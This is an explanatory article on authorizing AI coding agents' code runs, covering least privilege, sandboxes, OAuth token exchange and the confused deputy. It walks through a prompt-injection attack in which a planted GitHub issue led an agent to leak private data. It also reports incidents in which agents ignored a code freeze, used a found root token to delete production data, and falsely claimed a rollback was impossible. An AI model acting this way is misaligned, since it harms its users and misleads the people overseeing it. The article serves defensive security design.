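# Authorizing code runs by AI agents

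## What is being authorized when an agent runs code

A coding agent is a program that passes a person's request to a large language model and carries out the steps the model proposes. It opens files, runs commands, edits code and sends requests to other computers. Authorization is the branch of computer security concerned with which party may perform which operation on which object. When an agent executes code, its commands change real files, databases and deployments, so an authorization rule has to determine which changes are allowed.

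More depends on that rule now that some agents have greater access. In *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers at the AI company Anthropic write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give their model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service. They now grant such access routinely and report that their developers are more productive for it.

An agent needs permission for each *run*, which is one bounded execution of code for one task, from admission to termination. A run may consist of a single command or several hundred.

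### From a request to a command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness performs the action, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

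*How OpenAI Codex Works*, a ByteByteGo newsletter article, describes a typical sequence for a bug-fix request. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a style error, runs the tests once more and commits the result.

Codex has a shell tool, which accepts the same commands a person could type into a terminal. This makes the list of tools a poor guide to what an agent can do. Even a seemingly harmless action like running a test suite executes whatever code the test files and their dependencies contain, including any the model has just written.

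The operating system controls access to local files by checking which user account a process runs under, so a command started in a developer's terminal can normally open any file the developer can. A remote service cannot inspect the process that sends it a request, so it checks a credential (a password, key or token sent with the request) and applies the permissions attached to that credential. The service cannot tell from an ordinary password whether a person typed the command or a model proposed it, or which task the command serves.

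### Maya's failing test

Maya is a hypothetical developer whose employer lets her read and write repositories 1 to 40, which store code and its history. She may also read the staging database, which her team uses to rehearse releases, and the production database, which the live product uses. She may deploy new versions of the software. She asks an agent to fix a failing test on one branch, or separate line of changes, in repository 7.

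For this the agent needs to do four things:

- read the code on that branch;
- download the packages that the tests depend on;
- run the tests, which in this case use made-up data;
- write its fix back to the same branch.

Maya could also rewrite the other 39 repositories and every other branch of repository 7, read the real records in production, or deploy. The task requires none of this. But if the agent starts in her terminal with her logins in place, all of it is part of the run's *effective authority*, meaning everything the run can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach.

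The gap matters even if nobody distrusts Maya or the agent. Anthropic explains in its guide to secure deployment that traditional software follows predetermined code paths, while an agent generates its actions as it goes, and the material it reads can steer them. A README file in repository 7 might contain unusual instructions, and the agent might act on them, which security engineers call prompt injection. The model can also produce the same commands by mistake, with no attacker involved.

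### Permission and the machinery behind it

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* covers attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which a system decides whether to allow access based on properties of the requester, the object and the circumstances. The guide distinguishes two terms that people often confuse in everyday speech. *Authentication* verifies that a party is entitled to the identity it presents. *Authorization* is the decision to permit or deny that party access to an object. Maya's password authenticates her, but it doesn't determine whether she may deploy this afternoon.

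According to the same guide, a program can be the requesting party, but a computer's operations must generally be on behalf of a person or organization with the authority to perform them. An agent's request therefore involves two parties, Maya and the agent, and a system needs to record both.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a party should get only the rights its task requires. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) includes this rule in its definition of zero trust, an approach to security that never trusts a request because of where it comes from on the network. For Maya's task, least privilege means write access to one branch and no database access.

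Two components put such a rule into effect. The *policy decision point* determines whether the applicable policies allow a request (NIST, *Glossary*), and the *enforcement point* then lets the request through or stops it. The two can come from different suppliers. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has published a common interface that enforcement points can use to query decision points, and it leaves the policies to whoever runs the system.

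An enforcement point works only if requests have to pass through it. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport security checkpoint, where everyone who reaches the boarding area is trusted and isn't checked again. They conclude that enforcement should be as close to the resource as possible. For example, an agent harness that looks for the words "git push" in each command will miss a test script that pushes by some other means, but a check in front of the service that hosts the code will catch both.

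### What a sandbox settles

A sandbox limits which files a process can open or change and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Commands can modify files only inside the current working directory, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that connects to approved domains. The operating system applies these limits to every script and subprocess that a command starts. OpenAI's Codex has a similar sandbox, and according to the documentation page *Sandbox*, git, package managers and test runners inherit its limits.

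If Maya's run happens inside such a sandbox, it still has to reach the git host, the service that stores the team's code, so somebody adds that domain to the approved list. If the run also holds Maya's token, a command can push to any of her forty repositories without breaching the sandbox, because every connection goes to an approved address and every file change stays in the right folder. Anthropic's deployment guide warns about this combination of an allowed domain and a permissive credential.

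*Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, an article from the software company Permit.io, clearly separates the question of how far a malicious process can move on a machine from the question of what it can do through legitimate interfaces. The article also predicts that most damaging incidents will look like authorized misuse. Permit.io sells authorization software, so the prediction deserves some caution, but such cases have been reported. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group, lists one in which an agent found an over-privileged token in a codebase and deleted PocketOS's production data and backups in nine seconds.

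Authorization is also insufficient without a sandbox. A decision point in front of the git host cannot stop a command on Maya's laptop from reading a private key from her disk. A run that obtains a new key has more effective authority than anyone approved.

A sandbox also may not cover all of an agent's tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic gives a similar caution about the per-command sandbox in Claude Code. An agent with a tightly confined shell can therefore also have a database tool outside the sandbox that holds a production password.

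For these reasons, the claim in Anthropic's 2025 post that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection is too strong. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the proxy by default trusts the hostname the client supplies, which code inside the sandbox could exploit to reach hosts not on the allowlist. *How to govern AI-agent code execution in enterprise environments* (Emeni, 2026) makes a more modest claim that holds up better: a sandbox does not stop a model from following malicious instructions, but it reduces what the manipulated code can reach.

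The web version of Claude Code combines the two controls. Anthropic keeps the real git credentials outside the sandbox. The git program inside sends a limited credential to a proxy, which checks the credential and the content of the request, for instance that a push goes only to the configured branch. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request. The proxy is the right place to enforce the limits, and this setup is close to what Maya's task needs. It would allow a push to her branch but block one to repository 8, even if the real token permitted both.

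### The inputs to the decision

The decision about a run can be written as a function:

*permit or deny = f(initiator, agent identity, delegated scope, code origin, operation, target resource, data class, time)*

| Input | Meaning | In Maya's run |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | The person, schedule or event on whose authority the run starts | Maya |
| Agent identity | An identity of the agent's own, distinct from the initiator's | The coding agent's account |
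| Delegated scope | The part of the initiator's authority handed to the agent for the task | Work on one branch of repository 7 |
| Code origin | Where the code came from: repository, revision, author, builder or generating process | Existing code on the branch, downloaded packages, the model's edits |
| Operation | What the run asks to do | Read, test, push |
| Target resource | The specific object the run reads or changes | That branch |
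| Data class | A label for how sensitive the data is and what handling it requires | Internal source code, made-up test data |
| Time | Whether the request falls in the time window, the period in which the grant may be used | This morning |

Emeni gives nearly this list in a guide that the cloud company Northflank published in August 2026. The guide advises organizations to authenticate the initiator first, then compare the agent's smaller authority with the run's action and target, the resources it would affect, the origin of its code, the class of data involved and the time of the run. The list comes from one vendor, which sells sandboxes, and isn't a standard. The version in the guide's opening summary leaves out data class and time.

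The closest thing to a standard form, a draft interface for decision points from OpenID Foundation (2025), has only four fields. It takes a subject, an action, a resource and a context, and returns a decision. The eight inputs fit these fields fairly easily. The operation is the action, the target and data class describe the resource, and the code origin, delegated scope and time can go into the context. The subject is harder to fill in, since Maya and the agent both qualify. But the interface does not require the context to include the code's origin, and an organization could use the interface correctly while ignoring half of the eight inputs.

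Writing the decision as a function also shows that the text an agent reads is not one of the inputs. Suppose the README in repository 7 tells the agent to deploy. The text may change what the agent attempts, but it doesn't change Maya's delegation or the operations it covers, so the deployment request should fail. Emeni advises basing authorization on the resulting operation and ignoring where the instruction came from. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) take the compatible position that information an agent picks up while working can inform its choices but doesn't give it authority.

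### Why the permission belongs to the run

An administrator might prefer to vet the agent once and give it an account with suitable rights. Plenty of ordinary software gets its permissions this way, which is reasonable when someone can review the program's code in advance.

A standing permission suits agents badly because the same agent does different jobs. Tomorrow Maya may ask it to draft a database change in repository 12, and at night a schedule may start it with no person present. A standing permission that covers every job has to include everything any of those jobs needs, and every run then gets all of it. The agent fixing a test would hold database rights because some other run once needed them. Zhou and Zhang observe that tasks sharing one model can differ in both identity and grants, and that the availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke, not what it is allowed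 to do.

Admission sets the limits of a run, and enforcement points still check individual requests against those limits. Rose and colleagues reject the assumption that a successful login makes all later requests equally valid, and they hold that access to one resource should not automatically bring access to another. Emeni applies the same idea to agents, so passing tests in a sandbox does not in itself give code permission to deploy.

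Vetting the agent is still useful for setting the maximum permissions a run can receive. Emeni recommends that organizations register each route by which an agent can execute code, with an owner, an approved purpose and the permitted tools, data classes and destinations. A run can then receive fewer permissions than the registration allows, but never more.

Anthropic acknowledges that users who must constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve. It reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though this figure measures interruptions, not harm. Each run can still be authorized without asking a person every time, because software can decide the routine cases. OpenAI (2026) describes using such rules for Codex internally. The agent may view proposed code changes without asking, while other commands need approval.

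A harder objection is that least privilege requires someone to know what the task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Maya's test may fail because of one wrong line on the branch, or because a shared library in repository 12 has changed, and nobody knows which until the agent has looked. If the library is the cause, the agent can request read access to repository 12, and the decision point can evaluate that request with its new target. This delays Maya somewhat. Granting access to all forty repositories at the start would avoid the delay, but whenever the fault was on the branch, the agent would have access to 39 repositories it didn't need.

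## Why an agent should not use a developer's session or a shared administrator token

Many developers never give their agent its own permissions. They start it in a terminal, and it uses whatever logins are already there. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for AI agents, describes this as a common and convenient way to deploy them. Developers can also create one powerful token and paste it into the agent's configuration, where a whole team can use it. Either way, a run can do everything the session or token allows, whatever its task.

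### What comes with Maya's terminal

Any program Maya starts in her terminal can open her files, and it also gets a copy of her environment variables, which are named settings that the terminal keeps in memory. Developers often put passwords and API keys in these variables, and any command the agent runs can print the whole list.

The agent can usually use Maya's cloud login too. Signing in to a cloud provider from the command line tends to leave a credential in a file in the home directory, and the provider's tools look for that file when they run. An agent that calls the same tools doesn't have to log in, and it can deploy if Maya is allowed to.

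Maya may also have a signing key, which lets colleagues verify that a commit came from her. Many developers unlock their key once in the morning and leave it loaded in a helper program. Even if the agent cannot read the key, it can request a signature from the helper and create a commit with Maya's valid signature on code she may never have seen.

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to that site. An agent that controls Maya's browser can therefore act as her on every site where she is logged in, including sites that asked for a code from her phone, since she entered the code before the agent started.

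Nobody decided that fixing a test in repository 7 required any of these credentials. Security engineers call this kind of access *ambient authority*, meaning authority that applies to every request a program makes without being chosen for that request. For example, a "git push" command specifies a destination but normally not a credential, so Git looks for one that works and uses it.

### What a shared token changes

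A shared administrator token has the same problem, and it also lets people use agents to exceed their own permissions. Maya's session limits an agent to what Maya may do. If her team's agents all use an administrator's token, a new colleague with access to only two repositories can ask an agent to change any repository the administrator can.

These tokens are usually *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. NIST points out that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Anyone who copies one can use it from another machine, and the service will treat the request as genuine.

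On GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, the older "classic" personal access tokens reach every repository and organization that their owner can reach, and they may stay valid forever (GitHub, 2022). With the newer *fine-grained* tokens, the owner can select individual repositories and grant specific permissions on them, such as reading code but not changing it. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, neither kind can give its holder more access than the owner has. This limit is much less useful when the owner is an administrator than when the owner is Maya.

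### How much of the authority goes unused

Excess permissions were common before coding agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs triggered by events in a repository) had more privilege than they needed. It also cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they had.

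The share of over-privileged workflows measures how common excess permissions are, but not how large or dangerous the excess is. Microsoft sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and an unused permission isn't always unnecessary. A permission to restore backups, for example, might go unused for years before the company urgently needs it. Both figures describe the accounts and automation that agents now inherit, not agents themselves. Given these figures, a developer's existing permissions are unlikely to match what a particular task needs.

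Human users leave most of their excess permissions unused. Maya has been able to delete a production database for years and has never had a reason to try. An agent searching for a way past an error may try things she wouldn't. Parkinson and colleagues tested 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. So it isn't safe to assume that an agent won't use permissions it doesn't need.

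### Whose name is in the log

When an agent uses Maya's credential, the target records only Maya as the actor. This is called impersonation. *Agent authorization*, an article by AuthZed, which sells authorization software, notes that if a coding agent on your laptop tried to destroy the production repository, the action would look like yours. With delegation, the log would show that the agent acted and that Maya had asked it to.

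Maya may get the blame for something she never asked the agent to do, and she can also blame the agent for something she did herself. NIST warns that running agents under a user's authorization undermines *non-repudiation*, which means that a party can't credibly deny its own actions later. Banks and hospitals depend on non-repudiation for payments and health records.

Logs are even less useful under a shared token. If ten people's agents use it, the git host records all their work under one name, and investigators have to work out who did what from chat histories and timestamps. There may also be no investigation at all. Enterprise Security Tech's *CISA and Global Cyber Agencies Push Identity-First Security Model for Agentic AI* describes a scenario from guidance published by CISA, the NSA and allied cyber agencies, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments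 or modifies contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit log.

### Turning off the agent without turning off Maya

Suppose Maya notices that the agent is changing files in repository 12. She can stop the process, but a script may already have sent her credentials elsewhere, so she has to revoke them. That logs her out of the git host and the cloud account just when she needs both to repair the damage.

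Revoking a shared token stops every other agent that uses it, and perhaps the nightly release. An administrator who expects this disruption may wait for more evidence before acting, which gives an attacker more time. In *Your agent should not inherit your admin token*, Khare suggests that managers ask whether they can remove an agent's access without removing a human's. Giving the agent its own credential makes this possible.

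An agent that uses an employee's identity can also stop working when that employee's access changes. AuthZed describes a customer-service agent that stops working because the employee whose identity it used has changed roles. Similarly, a GitHub personal access token stops working when its owner loses access to the resource, even if the rest of the team still depends on it.

### The confused deputy

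Careful logging and quick revocation wouldn't address the danger of an agent with broad authority reading text from a stranger. The classic account of this danger is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare allowed it to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

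Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare. It acted as a deputy for both but had no way to specify whose authority to use for a particular write, so it confused the two.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to its own directory, but some customers might have good reasons to put output there. It could refuse to write to any file with the billing file's name, but the directory had other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but later found that some applications needed more than two.

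Hardy's preferred repair is a *capability*, a reference that identifies one object and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that systems based on access control lists, which record who may use each resource, separate a resource's name from the authority to use it. Someone without that authority can therefore pass the name to a program that has that authority. The paper adds that, in practice, these systems treat all processes in a user account as the same subject, so they treat Maya's agent as Maya.

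Someone who writes a README in repository 7 can exploit the same weakness. They may have no access to repository 8, but they can still include an instruction that names it. If the agent follows the instruction, Maya's login authorizes the action.

The problem is harder for an agent than for Hardy's compiler, which would have used the right authority if it had been able to express the choice. A model that has followed a hostile instruction may deliberately choose the wrong credential, so giving the agent several credentials and asking it to pick the appropriate one is weak protection. It is better to give the run only the credentials its task needs.

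### Private data through a public issue

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, describes an attack on a user who has connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. This server is a program that provides GitHub's functions to an agent as tools. The researchers tested the attack on demonstration repositories they had set up themselves.

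The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public GitHub repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. The user then made a harmless request, asking the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It collected information from the private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

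The attack did not require a software bug. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could see the private information because the server accessed GitHub through the user's account. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Parkinson and colleagues use this case to show how much authority such a connection can give an agent. A classic token with the "repo" scope, which covers private repositories, gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. The researchers counted the tools in an August 2026 server release, so the numbers may not match the version that Invariant Labs attacked 15 months earlier.

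A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the leak, as Parkinson and colleagues note. The agent could not have read the private repositories or opened the pull request. If the next task required writing to the public repository, a token limited to that repository would still have blocked access to the private ones. The hostile text could then have made the agent damage the public repository, but not expose the salary.

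Invariant Labs also recommends limiting access, although it considers ordinary token permissions too rigid and offers its own product instead. Its sample rule, which stops an agent from using more than one repository per session, would also have blocked this attack. But the rule applies only to tool calls, so a script could get around it, whereas GitHub itself enforces a token's limits.

### Three deletions

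In the GitHub test an attacker wrote the instruction. Overbroad credentials have also featured in incidents where no attacker was involved.

The first happened in July 2025 at SaaStr, a business that was building an application with a coding agent from the software platform Replit. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, briefly describes it. On the ninth day of the project, after repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command that changed the structure of the live database. The command erased records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

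The slides identify two relevant mistakes. The freeze existed only as words that the model could ignore, and one credential reached both the development and production databases. With a credential for only the development database, the same command could have damaged only development data. This restriction would not have hindered the project that day, because nobody needed to change production during a freeze. The false claim about the rollback is also a good reason to keep a log outside the agent.

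The second case is more disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had operator-level permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to review the changes.

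Amazon rejected the story in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the company said the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

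Amazon's account of AI's part is open to question. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. The dispute matters less for authorization. If Amazon is right, the cause was an engineer's overbroad role, which the tool used. A role that allowed updates to Cost Explorer but not deletion of its environment would have stopped the reported action, whether a person or an agent tried it. This conclusion is conditional because Amazon's reply does not describe the role in detail or confirm the deletion.

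The third is the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates it to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the production data and backups with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

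The agent was working in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database says the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched the codebase and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls this a root token. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the company hadn't realized the token allowed such a deletion, and that the company eventually recovered the data. The Verge also cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account.

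In the PocketOS case, a narrow credential for the agent would not have been enough. Even if PocketOS had given the agent a token that worked only in staging, the agent would still have found the other token in a file it could read. Its effective authority included every usable credential in such files. PocketOS needed either to restrict that token so that it could not delete production volumes, or to keep the file out of the run.

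### When the agent can do more than its user

In most of these cases the agent had roughly the authority of the person or company it worked for, but an agent can also end up with more. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a test it ran in *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026). It set up a finance server with three permissions: to read your own salary, to read everyone's, and to change anyone's. Charlie, a fictional engineer, had the first. Alice, who plans compensation, had the first two, and Bob, in the finance chief's office, had all three.

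Okta first registered the agent as a service application, an account type for ordinary software that communicates with other software. Charlie's agent requested permission to read every salary, then to change salaries, and received both. Alice's agent also received permission to change salaries. Okta then gave the agent its own identity and used a method that let the server check the user's permissions. The server refused all three requests. Bob's requests succeeded under both arrangements, as they should have.

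Like Tymshare's customer, Charlie could ask a program with more access to do something he couldn't do himself, in his case read the chief executive's salary. Attribution also fails, because the token his agent received names Charlie as the user and doesn't mention an agent. A log based on it would show him using a permission he never had.

Okta sells the arrangement that passed. The other failed because its server was configured to check each request against the application's permissions and ignore the user's. A service application that could only read its user's own salary would have refused Charlie, but it would have been useless to Alice and Bob. An agent that serves many people through one account needs enough authority for the user with the most access, unless something also checks who is asking. The test demonstrates this problem clearly, but it doesn't show how often companies have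 it, and its evidence is issued tokens, not changed salaries.

### "The agent represents me"

The obvious objection is that Maya's agent, unlike a colleague or contractor, does her own work, on her laptop and at her request. If she may push to forty repositories, it seems unnecessary to stop a program from doing so for her, just as it would be strange to give her text editor a separate account.

AuthZed takes this argument seriously, even though it would benefit from rejecting it. It says impersonation is fine for a coding agent that runs on your laptop, provided you review its output before anything goes upstream. It also concedes that impersonation is the easiest arrangement to use. A narrow credential takes time to set up, and sometimes it isn't available. For example, GitHub's fine-grained tokens can't yet access its package registry or several organizations at once. If the tests in repository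 7 need a package from that registry, Maya has to arrange a second credential.

But Maya can only reject a change if she reviews it before it takes effect. She can't reject a database deletion that took nine seconds, or recall private data that the agent has already posted. AuthZed's exception therefore holds when the agent can only prepare work for her to inspect, and an agent with her cloud login and browser cookies can do much more than that.

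Another problem with the objection is that an agent can represent someone without holding all of that person's permissions. AuthZed gives the example of a chief executive who asks an agent for a competitive analysis. The executive can also dismiss employees and approve wire transfers, but asking for the analysis doesn't delegate either power. Similarly, you can have a human assistant book flights on your behalf without giving them the password to your bank account.

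Not all of Maya's permissions are hers to pass on. Her employer gave them to her for her job and expected her to use them with some judgment. It may have been willing to let Maya read production records, but not to let every program she installs read them. The case for letting her share her permissions is much stronger on her own computer, with her own hobby projects and nobody else's data, because she would bear most of the loss.

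The objection does establish an upper limit. If the agent acts for Maya, it shouldn't be able to do anything that Maya can't, which is the limit that Okta's service application lacked. Within that limit, the task should determine what the agent can access. For the failing test, the agent still needs only one branch of repository 7. A fine-grained token can keep it out of the other 39 repositories, but the token's permission to write code applies to the whole of repository 7, so something else has to check the branch.

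## How the initiator's identity travels with the run

If Maya's agent doesn't use her login, the git host needs another way to identify whom the agent is working for. For this, companies often use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a program use someone's account at a service without having the password. When you let an app read your work calendar, for example, it usually gets an OAuth token. The *authorization server* issues these tokens, and in a company it is often part of the employee sign-in system.

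*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension called token exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another. RFCs are numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards.

### Trading Maya's token for a narrower one

When Maya signs in and asks for the fix, the harness receives a *subject token*, which represents her. It also has an *actor token*, which represents the agent. It sends both to the authorization server to request a new token, and specifies the service where the new token will be used and the permissions, or *scope*, it should have there.

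The server must validate both tokens. It can also require the requesting program to authenticate, and Jones and colleagues warn that without this step anyone holding a stolen token could trade it for others. The server then applies the company's policy on whether this agent may act for Maya and what access it may have. It can refuse the request or grant a smaller scope than the agent requested. If it grants a smaller scope, it must list that scope in its response.

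The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields called claims. Decoded, the token for Maya's run might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud": "https://git.example.com",
  "scope": "repo7:read repo7:fix-test:write",
  "exp": 1791369000
}
```

- `iss` is the authorization server that issued the token.
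- `sub`, the subject, is the person the agent is working for.
- `act`, the actor, is the agent.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept the token.
- `scope` lists the permissions. Each service defines its own scope names, and the ones here are made up. Naming Maya's branch only helps if the git host can enforce a limit that fine.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:30 UTC on 7 October 2026.

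The agent also needs to download packages, and it might request one token for both the git host and the company's package registry. But every scope in the request applies to both services, so asking for read and write access would include permission to publish packages. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

The authorization server can check Maya's token to see whether the agent may act for her. An optional claim in the token, `may_act`, names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can refuse if another program presents the token. The claim only identifies that party. An audience or expiry time inside it has no meaning, so the claim can't restrict the agent to acting for Maya only at the git host or only until noon.

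The exchange shows that the agent had a valid token of Maya's and that the rules let it act for her, but not that she asked for this particular task. A faulty harness could use the same token to start a second run that she never requested, and the server would not detect a problem. The company therefore needs a separate record of her request, which the harness can create when it admits the run.

### Delegation and impersonation

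The actor token is optional. If the harness sends only Maya's token, the new token will have her name in `sub` and no `act` claim, so it will identify only Maya to the git host. This is impersonation. Delegation needs both tokens, and even then the authorization server's configuration determines whether the new token names the agent. A company that wants delegation should decode an issued token to check that it does.

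Impersonation through token exchange is still much safer than giving the agent Maya's session. Jones and colleagues note that the server can limit the impersonation by scope or time, or allow it only once. If Maya's agent impersonated her at the git host for half an hour, with access to one branch, it could do no more damage than under delegation, though the log would differ.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want services to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that it has permission for what it does. Maya's token covers her identity and the permissions, but its `act` claim doesn't indicate whether the actor is a program. In the RFC's example, the actor is an account called admin@example.com.

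None of this helps when an agent clicks through websites in Maya's browser, because the sites receive her cookies, not a token that names the agent. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, describes such an agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

### Where the agent's own identity comes from

An actor token is only useful if the agent can prove that it is the agent the token names. It can do this with a *workload identity*, which is an identity for a piece of running software. SPIFFE is a widely used framework for workload identities. Its accompanying software, SPIRE, automatically gives each program a short-lived cryptographic identity document and replaces it regularly, so the program doesn't need a permanent key in a file, where another program might find it.

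SPIRE identifies a program by examining the infrastructure it runs on, so the organization has to control that infrastructure. South points out that an outside service can't see the infrastructure and has no basis for trusting the result. Maya's company could use SPIFFE with a git host that it runs itself, but an external host would need some other reason to accept the agent's identity. A workload identity also doesn't show how the agent will behave, and that behavior may change when someone switches the model behind it. South suggests adding the model and its version to the identity so that a policy can depend on them.

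Cloud providers now sell services that combine the user's and the agent's identities. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes how Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, does this. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, AgentCore creates a workload identity when a company deploys an agent on it. When the agent works for a user, it sends AgentCore that user's token. AgentCore verifies the token and returns a new one that represents "the identity of both the workload and the user", according to AWS's *get_workload_access_token_for_jwt*.

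The agent can use the combined token to retrieve credentials for outside services from a vault, which stores them separately for each pair of agent and user. An agent working for Maya therefore can't retrieve a credential that it obtained for her colleague.

But the combined token may never reach the git host. AWS says downstream services can base their decisions on both identities, yet an outside service normally receives the credential from the vault, and that credential may not identify the agent. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* describes a similar token that works only with the company's own identity service. To find out which agent pushed a change, an investigator may have to match the git host's log with the cloud provider's.

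Products also differ in which claim names the user and which names the agent. AWS describes a custom extension of its sign-in service, Cognito, that puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `onBehalfOf`. This reverses the layout in RFC 8693. A git host built for the RFC's layout would look up the agent's permissions instead of Maya's. If the agent's account had more access than Maya, she could get access she shouldn't have, as Charlie did in Okta's salary test.

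### Tying the token to a key

Maya's new token may still be a bearer token, so it needs protection against theft. *RFC 9449* defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) for this purpose. The program that requests the token creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The program signs a new proof with the private key for every request it makes. Someone who copies the token from a log doesn't have the private key, so they can't produce a proof.

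Each proof contains the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service compares these with the request it receives. It can also require each proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied. Otherwise, malicious code could prepare proofs with future dates and send them to an attacker for later use.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. In a git push over HTTPS, the address identifies the repository, but the body names the branch, so nothing in the proof shows whether a push is to Maya's branch or to the main branch of repository 7. The encrypted connection normally keeps outsiders from changing the body on the way, but the git host still has to check that the push is to the right branch. Fett and colleagues say that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide on access.

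DPoP also can't guarantee security once an attacker can run code inside the program that holds the key. This is a serious limit for coding agents, since Maya's run executes downloaded packages. Even if a package can't copy the private key, it may be able to request signatures and send the proofs to another machine, where an attacker can use them. Keeping the token and key outside the sandbox, in a proxy that checks each request, helps. The web version of Claude Code handles git credentials this way.

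### Runs that nobody asked for in person

Maya was signed in when she asked for the fix, so the harness had a subject token to exchange. Many runs start without one. They still need authority from someone entitled to give it, and the event that starts a run often involves no such person. Permission to start a run doesn't authorize everything the run does. Tymshare's customer was allowed to start the compiler but had no right to change the billing file.

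Suppose an agent updates the packages in repository 7 every night at two. A schedule has no permissions of its own, so the authority must come from whoever approved the job. One option is to let the agent use its own identity, with permissions that a named owner has approved for this job. AgentCore has a separate function for this, *GetWorkloadAccessToken*, which AWS describes as being for agents "not acting on behalf of a user". The other option is to keep using Maya's authority. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens after the user has left.

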